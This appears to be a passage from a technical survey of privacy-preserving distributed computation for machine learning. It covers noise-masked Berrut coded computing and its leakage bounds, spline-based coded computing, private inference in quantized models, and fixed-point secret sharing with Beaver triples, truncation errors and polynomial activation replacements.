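Without noise, a server whose point is close to an input's point receives almost exactly that input. *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing for Federated Learning* (Martínez-Luaña, Díaz-Redondo and Fernández-Veiga, 2024) therefore adds m blocks of Gaussian noise to the curve. The noise blocks have their own points, b + cos((2j+1)π/(2m)), where b is a shift chosen by the client. Each noise value has variance σ²/m. The servers' computation and the decoding do not change. *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing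 applied to general distributed learning* (Martínez-Luaña, Fernández-Veiga and colleagues, 2025) extends the scheme to data of any shape and to training on several owners' data.

Both papers number the input points before the noise points, so the signs do not always alternate along the line. With one input at 0 and noise points at 2.71 and 1.29, the denominator is zero near 0.75. A server close to that point would receive an enormous number, and the curve would be useless for interpolation. The client has to sort all the points before it assigns the signs.

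The leakage bound uses channel capacity, as in the analog versions of Shamir's scheme and Lagrange coding. Let A be the matrix of weights that the inputs have in the shares of t colluding servers, and B the matrix of weights that the noise blocks have. If no input value exceeds r in size, the bound is

leakage per data point ≤ (1/k) · log₂ det(I + (m·r²/σ²)(BBᵀ)⁻¹AAᵀ),

taken for the worst group of t servers. The formula assumes that the inputs in a batch are uncorrelated. If a share mixes two inputs equally and the two always have the same value, the signal in it has twice the power that the formula allows for.

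Dividing the total leakage bound by k gives an average, which can hide an uneven leak. One experiment from 2025 mixes ten images and uses 50 servers. One image is at the point 0.1564, and the nearest server is at 0.1596. In that server's share, a noise block whose point is 0.1 away has only about 3% of the image's weight. A bound of 0.70 bits per data point allows the colluders to learn 7 bits about a given pixel of one image and nothing about the other nine.

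The matrix BBᵀ also has to be invertible, which requires at least as many noise blocks as colluders. The 2024 experiments do not satisfy this condition. They split 1,000 rows of data and 1,000 rows of noise into blocks of 50 rows, giving 20 blocks of each. Fifty colluding servers then have 50 linear equations in 40 unknown blocks. Since all the points are public, they can solve for the data, limited only by rounding errors.

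Yet Martínez-Luaña and colleagues report a leakage of 0.197 bits for these 50 servers and conclude that 98.62% of the information remains secure. In their privacy analysis, they regularise the noise matrix by raising its smallest eigenvalues until it can be inverted, which is equivalent to assuming noise that the client never added. The percentage compares the leak with 14.28 bits, the differential entropy of a uniform number between −10,000 and 10,000, although the inputs in the experiments only go up to 100. Differential entropy also changes with the unit of measurement, so the percentage does too.

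### What large noise does to a nonlinear network

Interpolation requires a smooth curve, and large noise makes the curve steep. The second derivative of f(u(z)) contains the term f″(u)·(u′)², which grows with the square of the noise if f is curved. The error bound can therefore grow with the square of the noise.

A network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero is piecewise linear, so its interpolation error grows only in proportion to the noise. But it has a worse problem, which appears even with a single neuron. To hide one input x, the client places x at point 0 and one noise value R at point 1, which gives the curve u(z) = (1 − z)x + zR. With R = 100, we can compare the inputs 1 and −1.

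| Server's point | Decoding weight | Share if x = 1 | Output | Share if x = −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −48.5 | 0 | −51.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −98 | 0 | −102 | 0 |

The client decodes 0.5 for x = 1 and −0.5 for x = −1, but the correct outputs are 1 and 0. Both results equal x/2, so the nonlinearity has disappeared. With six servers, the result is x/3 + R/6, which is 17.0 for x = 1 and 16.3 for x = −1. In each case the noise alone determines which servers receive a positive number, so each server computes a linear function of x.

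A server can detect the sign of x only if its point is so close to 0 that the noise in its share is no larger than x in magnitude. With the usual points, it takes about 160 servers for one to be that close, and that server would then receive the input with almost no protection.

This conflict between privacy and nonlinearity can be calculated exactly. Suppose a neuron receives x + N, where x is between −r and r and the noise N has standard deviation σ. The input can affect the sign only if N is also between −r and r. The probability of this is 2Φ(r/σ) − 1, which is also the distinguishing advantage for a single masked number. At a noise ratio of 1,000, the data can change the sign of only about one neuron in 1,250. For a neuron with many inputs, r is the bound on the weighted sum of the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum of the noise.

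The same happens in a network of any depth. If the noise determines the sign at every neuron, each server's output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. The client's estimate also has this form, because the decoding weights do not depend on the servers' answers. With an S-shaped function, even the linear part disappears, because large positive numbers give outputs close to 1 and large negative numbers give outputs close to 0. In the example with four servers, the client would decode 0.5 for both inputs instead of 0.73 and 0.27.

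Polynomials do not have this problem, because their values far from the data determine their values near it. The client can therefore recover the result if it has enough digits. A general network can behave differently near real inputs than far from them, so extra digits do not help if no server evaluates the network near those inputs.

### Experiments with the private versions

The 2024 paper tests single functions instead of networks. With 200 servers and data values up to 100 in magnitude, adding noise reduced accuracy by 0.008% for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and by 0.071% for the S-shaped sigmoid. The nominal σ is 10,000, but the client divides the variance by 1,000, so each noise value has a standard deviation of 316. The loss is probably this small because the noise is only about three times as large as the largest data values and many servers are close to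 a data point.

In their 2025 experiments, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues train three models. In the setting closest to inference, a single client owns the data and the servers only run the model forwards on mixtures of ten masked inputs. The client decodes the outputs, computes the error and updates the weights. The nominal σ is 30 for all three models.

| Model and data | Servers | Leakage bound per data point | Result without masking | Result with masking |
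|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 50 | 0.70 bits | 98% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
| Variational autoencoder, pictures of clothing | 30 | 1.0 bit | test loss 289.66 | test loss 290.00 |
| Cox regression, breast cancer survival | 70 | 0.70 bits | test loss 0.0 | test loss 0.0 |

For the convolutional network, the bound covers any ten colluding servers, but 0.70 bits per pixel is weak protection. A single number leaks this much under Gaussian noise when the ratio of signal amplitude to noise amplitude is 0.8. The formula is meant for complex signals and gives twice the value needed for real ones, so the equivalent ratio may be as high as 1.3. At ratios between 0.8 and 1.3, an attacker can tell the two extreme values apart about 80% to 90% of the time. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the bound allows a leak of up to 549 bits per image.

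Martínez-Luaña and colleagues also increased the noise for the convolutional network. The table compares the forward runs with two settings in which the images stay with several owners. In one, the owners train their own models and the servers combine masked copies. In the other, each owner trains a masked copy of the shared model on its own images.

| Nominal σ | Standard deviation of each noise value | Forward runs on masked images | Combining masked models | Training a masked model |
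|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| 50 | 9.1 | 98% | 95% | 73% |
| 100 | 18 | 98% | 86% | 45% |
| 200 | 37 | 98% | 83% | 24% |
| 400 | 73 | 94% | 83% | 10% |

The last column is the experiment with masked weights. Its final value, 10%, is what guessing among ten digits would give.

The results in the column for forward runs are much better, but they do not show that inference would work, because they measure the trained model's accuracy rather than the accuracy of the outputs the client decoded during training. As in the training experiments with Shamir's scheme, later updates can correct earlier errors, which is not possible in inference. Some servers' points are also close to an image's point, which helps the interpolation but exposes that image.

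Training took 84 seconds without masking and 6,831 seconds with it, of which 6,450 were spent exchanging data. That data included the updated model, which the client sent to every server after each batch. Inference would avoid most of this exchange because the weights do not change. The extra computation would remain, since with 50 servers and ten inputs per mixture, the servers together run the network five times for every input.

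### The version with verification

*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, July 2026) describes a version that can also detect deliberately wrong answers. The client decodes the result from several groups of servers and looks for differences too large to be interpolation error.

The experiment again used a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with servers running it on masked images. After five rounds of training, Berrut coding reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 98.1% without masking and 97.7% for analog Lagrange coding, which used polynomials in place of the nonlinear functions. These differences are similar in size to the change between rounds, as Berrut coding had been at 98.0% a round earlier.

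The paper also tests privacy with a membership inference attack, which tries to find out whether a given example was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, masking reduced the score from 0.620 to 0.502. But this attack targets models that several data owners train together, so it does not measure what a server learns from a masked input. The comparison is also uneven. Without masking, the attacker could make one owner's model overfit, which makes such attacks easier, but with masking it could examine only the combined model.

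For masked inputs, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the original and encoded data from samples of both. They obtained 1.012 bits, against a theoretical upper bound of 1 bit, and took the agreement as support for the bound. The excess may be due to sampling error, but an estimate above an upper bound does not confirm it.

### Smoothing splines instead of Berrut's formula

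General coded computing keeps the same three steps but replaces Berrut's formula with smoothing splines. These are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, choose the encoding curve u that minimises

(1/k) · Σⱼ |u(αⱼ) − xⱼ|² + λ · ∫ |u″(z)|² dz,

where xⱼ is the input at point αⱼ. The first term keeps the curve close to the inputs, and the second penalises bending. A larger λ gives a smoother curve that misses the inputs by more. The client decodes by fitting a second spline to the servers' answers in the same way. Neither curve requires any training.

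In the August 2026 paper, Moradi and colleagues prove that with at most S slow servers out of N, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as S³/N³. If S stays fixed, doubling the number of servers divides their bound on the typical error by about 2.8, while the bound for Berrut's formula halves. If each server is slow with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error can fall as fast as (log N)³/N³, where the logarithm has base 1/p. In a companion paper with the same main title, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) prove a rate of (q/N)^(6/5) when q servers deliberately return wrong answers.

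These theorems require a network with bounded first and second derivatives. This excludes the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because it has a corner. Some of the networks in the experiments have millions of parameters, including Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The spline method reconstructed their outputs more accurately than earlier coded-computing schemes, and its error fell faster as the number of servers grew. Unlike the experiments with private Berrut coding, these tests measure how close the decoded outputs are to the correct ones, which is what matters for inference.

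But general coded computing offers no privacy. The encoding curve has no randomness and passes close to every input, so a server whose evaluation point is near an input's point receives almost exactly that input. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that learning-theoretic coded computing, an earlier version of the method, had no privacy guarantee either.

A client could add noise points to the spline, but the error bound suggests that it would then need many more servers to keep the result accurate. The decoding part of the bound grows with the fourth power of the encoding curve's size, which includes how sharply the curve bends. Noise 1,000 times as large as the data could therefore multiply the bound on the squared error by 10¹². Since the bound falls with the cube of the number of servers, the client would need 10,000 times as many servers to bring it back down. The actual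 error may be smaller than the bound, but the spline decoder also computes a weighted sum of the servers' answers, with weights that do not depend on those answers, so if the noise determines the sign at every neuron, the client again gets only a linear function of its inputs.

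## Quantized models: accepting an approximate answer to leak less

In the schemes so far, the client accepts some inaccuracy so that servers learn less about its data. A server can similarly accept some inaccuracy to protect its weights. Raviv, Bitar and Yaakobi (2022), in *Information Theoretic Private Inference in Quantized Models*, study a single server that owns a model and a client that owns an input. The model is quantized, meaning that each weight takes one of a few values, in the basic case +1 or −1. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models with such weights.

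A neuron in the first layer has n weights w. The server publishes a message computed from w. It can post this message on a website once and use it for every client. The client replies with ℓ numbers, each a weighted sum of its data x. The server combines these numbers into the product w·x, runs the rest of the network alone and returns the output.

The leak about the weights is the mutual information between w and the published message, assuming all 2ⁿ weight vectors are equally likely. The client's loss of privacy is instead ℓ, the number of independent sums it reveals, because mutual information is usually infinite for exact sums of continuous data. If the data vary in c independent ways, at least c − ℓ of them remain unknown to the server.

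The number ℓ does not measure how sensitive the sums are. Even with ℓ = 1, the server learns w·x, either exactly or up to its sign. It also always learns the prediction, for example a patient's diagnosis.

### Hiding one sign per block

The scheme combines Boolean and real-valued arithmetic. If −1 stands for the bit 1 and +1 for the bit 0, multiplying signs is the same as adding bits modulo 2. The server divides the n positions into b blocks. In each block, it multiplies the first sign by each of the others and publishes the results, n − b bits in total. The client can tell which signs within a block agree, but not what the first sign is.

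The rest uses real numbers. The client assumes that every block starts with +1, adds up the data in each block with the resulting signs, and sends the b sums to the server. The server multiplies each sum by the block's true first sign and adds the results.

Here is an example with six weights in two blocks of three:

| Position | Weight | Sign the client uses | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.5 |
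| 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | 3 |

The server publishes −1 and −1 for the first block, and +1 and −1 for the second. The client sends the sums −0.5 and −2. The server flips the sign of the second sum and adds it to the first, getting −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which is w·x. The client learns four of the six weight bits, and the server learns two sums of the six data values.

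This version simplifies the scheme in *Private Inference in Quantized Models* (Deng, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023). In the original, the client sends b mixtures of the block sums and the server solves a system of linear equations, but it leaks the same information. In both versions, the client does the first layer's additions itself, so it saves no work on that layer.

### The limit for exact answers

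Raviv and colleagues prove that every exact protocol of this kind satisfies

leak about the weights + ℓ ≥ n.

The proof assumes that the server computes w·x as a polynomial in the client's answers. The result has to be correct for every x, so the coefficient of each data value must match on both sides. Therefore w is a linear combination of the ℓ weight vectors the client used in its sums. The client knows these vectors, so it knows an ℓ-dimensional subspace that contains w.

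Such a subspace contains at most 2^ℓ sign vectors, because ℓ suitably chosen entries determine all the others. Groenland and Johnston (2018) give the same maximum for vectors of zeros and ones in *Intersection sizes of linear subspaces with the hypercube*. The client is therefore uncertain about at most ℓ bits of w, so the message must have revealed at least n − ℓ. The scheme with b blocks reaches this limit.

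The paper says the polynomial's coefficients depend only on the published message. This can't be right, since the message would then determine w. In the scheme, the coefficients also depend on the secret first signs, and the proof still works with this correction.

The limit means that for each additional weight bit the server hides, the client must send it one more sum. In an example from Raviv and colleagues, the first layer has 1,000 inputs and ten neurons, with ten blocks per neuron. The server publishes 9,900 of the 10,000 weight bits, which leaves the client with 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities for the layer's weights. In return, the server receives up to 100 sums.

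That number is less reassuring because a client can also learn from the model's outputs. Raviv and colleagues accept this leak as unavoidable, but the published message makes it much easier to learn the weights this way. Suppose the model has one neuron and returns only the sign of w·x. A client that sets its data to zero outside one block learns that block's missing sign, so ten queries reveal all the weights. Without the message, the client would need at least 1,000 queries.

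Deng and colleagues reduce the leak for several neurons by handling them together. With ten neurons, they put two inputs in the same block if the inputs' weights are equal in all ten neurons or opposite in all ten. One sum per block then serves all ten neurons. With 512 blocks and 1,000 inputs, the client sends 512 sums and the stated leak is 4,880 bits. Repeating the single-neuron scheme with about as many sums would leak 9,490 bits. The server derives the grouping from the weights and publishes it, but the 4,880 bits don't include what the grouping itself may reveal. The method reaches the theoretical limit only for a few neurons, since an eleventh would require 1,024 blocks, more than there are inputs.

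Finer weights make the client reveal more. The server can treat m-bit weights as m separate sign vectors, but the client then reveals up to mb + 1 sums. For weights of −1, 0 and +1, as in the language models that *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) runs, Deng and colleagues have a scheme in which the client reveals 2b sums, while the lower limit is b. They leave open whether a better scheme exists.

### Publishing slightly wrong weights

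Deng and Raviv (2023), in *Approximate Private Inference in Quantized Models*, get below the limit by giving up exactness. The server first flips up to h randomly chosen signs in w, fewer than half of the signs in any block. It then publishes n − b bits about the changed vector, and the client again replies with b sums. These sums no longer determine w·x, so the server computes w′·x, where w′ is the closest vector to w that the sums allow. If a block has s signs and e of them are flipped, the server multiplies that block's sum by the changed block's first sign and by 1 − 2e/s.

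Suppose the server in the example flips the third sign. The client then sends −2.5 and −2. If the server only corrected the first signs, it would get −2.5 + 2 = −0.5, which is 2 below the correct answer of 1.5. It also multiplies the first sum by 1/3 and gets −2.5/3 + 2 ≈ 1.17, which is much closer.

With h = 1, the server may have flipped one of the six signs or none, so there are seven possible changes. Four weight vectors would fit the message if the client knew the change, so 28 fit in all. The leak falls from 4 bits to 1.2, although the server still publishes four bits. In general, the leak is

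n − b − log₂(number of possible changes).

Two different changes could give the same message only if they differed in every position of some block, which can't happen because the server flips fewer than half the signs in each block.

To bound the error, Deng and Raviv use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits it to ‖x‖ times the distance between w and w′. Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared data values. A block with e flips contributes 4e − 4e²/s to the squared distance. The total is largest when the flips are spread evenly, which gives

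error ≤ 2‖x‖ · √(h(1 − h/n)).

They compare this error with the full range of possible products, from −√n·‖x‖ to √n·‖x‖. As a share of that range, the error approaches zero as n grows, provided h grows more slowly than n. But few products come near the ends of the range. If the data are unrelated to the weights, the product is typically only about ‖x‖ in size, so the error is larger relative to the product than to the full range. The table shows both measures for 1,000 weights in ten blocks.

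| Signs flipped, at most | Bits leaked, out of 1,000 | Largest error, as a share of the full range | Typical error, relative to a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 980 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 912 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 708 | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 525 | 30% | 60% |

Accepting a typical error of 20% therefore reduces the leak by only about 8%. The published scheme also requires a Hadamard matrix with b rows, which is a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. None exists for b = 10, but the client can avoid needing one by sending the block sums directly.

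The approximation hides more bits of the weights, but it hardly makes the working model harder to copy. The server's answer depends on the weights only through the ten factors by which it multiplies the sums, so a client that worked out these factors from the model's outputs could reproduce every later answer without knowing which signs the server had flipped. The server should also publish only one message, because clients could compare several messages with independent flips and identify most of the changes.

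The client's data gain no protection at all, since the server still receives b exact sums.

### How much lower the leak could go

Deng and Raviv also prove a lower bound on the leak for servers that combine the client's sums linearly. Instead of counting the sign vectors in a subspace, they count those within a certain distance of it. In simplified form, the result is

leak ≥ n − ℓ·log₂n − ε²·(log₂n)² − 1,

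where ε is the largest error for data with ‖x‖ = 1. The bound is useful only if the client sends few sums, because it falls to zero once ℓ reaches n/log₂n, or about 100 for n = 1,000.

Even with fewer sums, the scheme leaks far more than the bound guarantees. For 1,000 weights, ten blocks and ten flips, the scheme leaks 912 bits, while the unsimplified bound guarantees a leak of only about 35. Much of this gap comes from an avoidable step in the proof. To limit the distance between w and w′, Deng and Raviv use a series of test inputs and lose a logarithmic factor. A single test input in the direction of w − w′ gives the distance directly, which raises the bound to about 690 bits.

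Approximation also helps in a related storage problem that does not involve privacy. In *Improved Bounds on Access-Redundancy Tradeoffs in Quantized Linear Computations*, Li and Wootters (2025) encode data across many machines so that a user can compute any sum of the data with weights of ±1 by reading only some of the machines. Their limit for exact answers uses the same count of sign vectors in a subspace, and schemes that allow an error of 0.1 can do better than that limit.

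### One server instead of several

The greatest advantage over multi-server sharing is that there is only one server, so the client does not have to find several that won't collude. The guarantees hold however much computing power either side has. Deng and colleagues took the idea from private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one. Most of that work assumes several servers with limited collusion. In their method, the client's data serve as the database, and the weights are the secret request.

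The weights are also secret only from the client, since the server owns them. The server runs all the later layers itself, so one exchange is enough for a network of any depth, and nonlinear functions cause no difficulty. But the server sees the values in every layer, unlike servers that hold only shares.

This makes the method unsuitable for wide layers. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the server obtains 4,096 products. With any number of blocks, it can then solve for the whole input unless the weight matrix is singular.

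Making the products approximate would not help much either. *Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) restates a 2007 theorem about data made up of n random bits. An attacker receives the products of the data with random sign vectors, whose number is proportional to n. If four fifths of these products have errors below a certain multiple of √n, the attacker can recover 99% of the bits. The products are typically about 0.7·√n in size, so errors large enough to prevent this attack grow with n as fast as the products do.

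Neither Raviv and colleagues nor the two follow-up papers test a trained network. The ten-neuron example is only a calculation of the leaks, and nobody has measured how flipped signs affect a model's predictions. The theory also assumes that weights are uniformly random, which is unlikely to be true of trained weights. If neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign, for instance, a client could guess how one block's first sign relates to the next.

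Researchers have tested other private methods on quantized networks. In *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with weights of ±1 and split the computation among the model owner, the data owner and an assistant. None of the three learns another's weights or input, but the assistant and the model owner could recover the input by pooling their shares. *Fiona* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one server, which computes on encrypted inputs. Restricting some weights to −1, 0 and +1 times a scaling factor made encrypted inference 1.7 to 2.4 times faster on three image and text networks and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The server learns neither the input values nor the prediction, but computing on encrypted data remains orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

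## Fixed-point sharing as the exact alternative

Fixed-point systems avoid the trade-off between leakage and accuracy by sharing scaled integers modulo a prime or a power of two. The shares reveal nothing about the data and add no noise to the result, but the servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation.

A prime modulus suits Shamir's scheme, because reconstructing the secret involves division. With a power-of-two modulus, most systems use additive sharing, in which the client sends one server a uniformly random number x₀ and the other x₁ = x − x₀. Processors already do arithmetic modulo 2³² or 2⁶⁴, since they drop any bits that do not fit. Numbers in the upper half of the range stand for negative values.

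Servers could also compute exactly on shared floating-point numbers, but this is slow. Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025), in *SoK*, cite a protocol that takes 49 rounds of communication to add two such numbers, whereas servers can add fixed-point shares without communicating.

### One multiplication with a random triple

Suppose two servers have to multiply the secret numbers 1.3 and 2.7. With four fractional bits, the client multiplies each by 16 and rounds, which gives x = 21 and y = 43. The modulus is 4,096.

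The product (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) contains x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, which neither server can compute alone. Donald Beaver's solution from 1991 uses a random triple a, b and c, where c = ab. A dealer prepares the triple before the input arrives and gives each server a share of all three numbers. The servers then publish d = x − a and e = y − b. Since a and b are uniformly random, so are d and e, and publishing them reveals nothing about x and y. The product is

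xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Each server computes the first three terms from its own shares, and server 1 also adds d·e.

| Quantity | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1,500 | 2,617 | 21 |
| y | 3,000 | 1,139 | 43 |
| a | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| b | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| c | 1,000 | 2,264 | 3,264 |
| d, published | 1,400 | 2,017 | 3,417 |
| e, published | 2,500 | 3,735 | 2,139 |
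| xy | 4,075 | 924 | 903 |
| xy after truncation | 254 | 3,898 | 56 |

The result 903 has eight fractional bits, because each factor had four. The last row shows truncation, which divides by 16 to get back to four. In SecureML, a 2017 system, each server truncates its share on its own. Server 1 divides 4,075 by 16 and rounds down to 254. Server 2 treats its share as the negative number 924 − 4,096 = −3,172, divides it to get −198, and stores that as 3,898. The two shares now add up to 56 modulo 4,096, which stands for 3.5, while the correct product is 3.51.

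The servers can use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same a, the difference between the published numbers would be the difference between the secrets.

If the weights are public, each server can multiply its share of the input by them without a triple. A language model still needs triples because its attention layers, which calculate how strongly each word relates to the others, multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the secret prompt.

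Every layer starts and ends with shares of the same kind, so the servers can compute any number of layers without returning to the client. *PUMA* (2023) relies on this to run the language model LLaMA-7B on three servers.

### Rounding, truncation and overflow

Rounding changes each number by at most half a unit in the last place, which is about 0.00006 with 13 fractional bits. Truncation usually adds an error of at most one unit in the last place.

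Occasionally, local truncation fails badly. Server 2 treats its share as negative, which works only if the two shares add up to more than the modulus. If the shares of 903 had been 500 and 403, which add up to less, the divisions would have given 31 and 3,866, and their sum stands for −12.4 instead of 3.5. The probability of such a failure is the size of the number divided by the modulus, here 903/4,096, or 22%. With a modulus of 2⁶⁴, it would be 5·10⁻¹⁷.

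More fractional bits make rounding more accurate but failures more likely. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues report that Piranha, a 2022 system paper, recommended 26 fractional bits with a 64-bit modulus after tests that did not draw random values and so never showed the failures. A later group recommended 15 bits. Before truncation, a product of size 8 with 26-bit factors is the integer 2⁵⁵, so truncation fails once in 512 times. With 15-bit factors, it fails once in two billion times.

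Piranha was not the only such case. In *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that many published systems used incorrect precision settings, which led to extremely low accuracy. They traced the mistakes mainly to simplified implementations.

Exact truncation never fails, but the servers must jointly compute the carries between bits, which takes extra rounds of communication. It also avoids a dispute about privacy. With local truncation, the random mask determines whether the result is one unit too high. Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that this violates the standard definition of security, and Santos and colleagues later proved the existing methods secure under an alternative definition.

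With 15 fractional bits and a 64-bit modulus, a sum of products can reach about 8.6 billion before it overflows. Local truncation becomes unreliable at much smaller values, so a client that chooses a modulus large enough to prevent truncation failures will rarely see an overflow.

### Replacing ReLU, GELU and softmax

Nonlinear functions can cause much larger errors. A server's share does not reveal whether the secret is positive, so the servers have to cooperate even to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many systems use a polynomial instead because the servers can evaluate it with additions and multiplications.

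Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, replace ReLU with

P(x) = 0.406 + 0.5x + 0.118x² − 0.00122x⁴

for inputs between −7 and 7. It returns 0.41 for an input of 0 and 2.87 for an input of 3. The typical error is 0.13, about a thousand times the error of 0.0001 that they measured from fixed-point arithmetic. Outside the interval the polynomial is useless: for an input of 20 it returns −138.

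An earlier method, PILLAR, adds a penalty during training that keeps the inputs inside the interval. But the penalty restricts what the network can learn, and accuracy falls by 2 to 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues recover most of this loss by starting from the weights of a trained ReLU network and training the new network to match the old one's output probabilities as well as the correct answers.

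| Network and images | ReLU | Polynomial, penalty only | Polynomial, full method | Full method, computed on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 70.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The loss from fixed-point arithmetic, which is the difference between the last two columns, is at most half a point with the full method. It reached 1.7 points for a ResNet-32 trained by imitation without starting from the old weights, so training also affects how well a network tolerates fixed-point errors.

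Wang and colleagues put the chance of a truncation failure at no more than 2⁻³⁷ per polynomial. Their calculation leaves out the 12 fractional bits of the coefficients, and including them raises the bound to about one in 40 million. Failures would still be rare, and they saw none in 1,000 inferences.

Language models contain functions that are harder to compute on shares. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *SecFormer* (2024) identifies three obstacles to computing it on shares: the exponential, the division and the search for the largest number, which programs first subtract from every number in the list to keep the exponentials small. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, involves the error function from statistics.

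*Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) describes some crude replacements. For example, MPCFormer replaces GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which gives 1.5 for an input of −4, where GELU is almost zero. Such models need retraining, and Zhao and Fang put the remaining loss of MPCFormer and SecFormer at 1 to 2%.

Their own method leaves the weights unchanged and makes the functions easier to compute. They noticed that extreme values inside a language model tend to occur at a few special tokens, such as full stops, line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Placing these tokens before the user's prompt confines most of the extreme values to known positions. Subtracting the same constant from every softmax input leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the servers don't need the exact maximum. Instead, the servers take the largest of four candidates from fixed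 positions, which is the true maximum more than 90% of the time and otherwise close to it.

A narrower range also helps with the normalisation layers, which divide by a square root. With its default settings, the older framework CrypTen computes reciprocal square roots accurately only for inputs between 0.1 and 145.6, a range that real models exceed. Zhao and Fang had to increase CrypTen's refinement steps from 3 to 11 for precise results, while their own version needs 2.

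The servers can also approximate a function accurately everywhere by using a different polynomial for each interval. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) does this with function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, between two servers. The servers publish x + r, where r is a random mask that neither knows. Each server then applies its own key to x + r, and neither key reveals r. For ReLU, the two results add up to 1 if x is positive and 0 if negative. The servers use a triple to multiply that total by x, which gives the exact ReLU. For GELU, the keys give shares of the coefficients of the polynomial that fits the interval containing x.

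### Why stronger privacy costs no accuracy

None of these errors depends on how well the shares hide the data. Real-valued shares need more noise to give more privacy, which leaves fewer correct digits. The mask on integer shares is already uniform over the whole range, so there is no noise level to raise. A higher collusion threshold requires more servers or a polynomial of higher degree, but the shares still encode the same integer.

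*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shamir's scheme with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and 13 fractional bits. The probability that a truncation fails is at most the size of the product divided by the prime, whether 3 or 20 servers may collude. For a product of size 16, that is at most about one in two billion. The convolutional network VGG16 truncates roughly 280,000 values for a small image, so even if all of them were that large, at most about one inference in 7,800 would contain a failure.

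Protection against dishonest servers doesn't change the resulting integers either. Wang and colleagues add 40 bits to each share to detect tampering, for a total of 128, which increases communication.

Privacy can still affect accuracy indirectly, by making some operations slow. Comparisons, which ReLU requires, are especially slow when the protocol has to withstand cheating, so Wang and colleagues used a polynomial instead. They could have kept ReLU, but inference would have taken longer.

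Some of these systems use function secret sharing in addition to uniform masks. It hides r only from attackers with limited computing power, as ordinary encryption does. Designers can strengthen this protection with longer cryptographic keys, again without affecting accuracy.

### Convolutional networks on up to 63 servers

Most fixed-point systems use two to four servers. In 2024, SSNet used Shamir's scheme to raise the number to five, and Zhang and colleagues now use up to 63. Zhang and colleagues use packed sharing, which puts k values into one polynomial, as Lagrange coding does. With 2d + 1 servers and polynomials of degree d, the scheme tolerates collusion among up to d − k + 1 servers. Packing more values therefore reduces communication but lowers the collusion threshold.

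After a multiplication, the servers' shares of the product lie on a polynomial of degree 2d. The servers add shares of a random mask and send the results to one server, which reconstructs the masked product, divides it by 2¹³ and distributes new shares of degree d. The servers then subtract their precomputed shares of the mask divided by 2¹³. This lowers the degree and truncates the product in a single round.

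The table shows the resources needed both to prepare and to run VGG16 on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. The fast network has a round-trip time of 0.2 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second, and the slow one has 40 milliseconds and 100 megabits per second.

| Servers | Collusion threshold | Values per polynomial | Megabytes per server | Seconds, fast network | Seconds, slow network |
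|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 2,271 | 55 | 787 |
| 21 | 7 | 4 | 1,338 | 48 | 1,045 |
| 31 | 12 | 4 | 1,328 | 73 | 1,528 |
| 63 | 20 | 12 | 695 | 139 | 2,269 |
| 63 | 3 | 29 | 546 | 84 | 2,082 |

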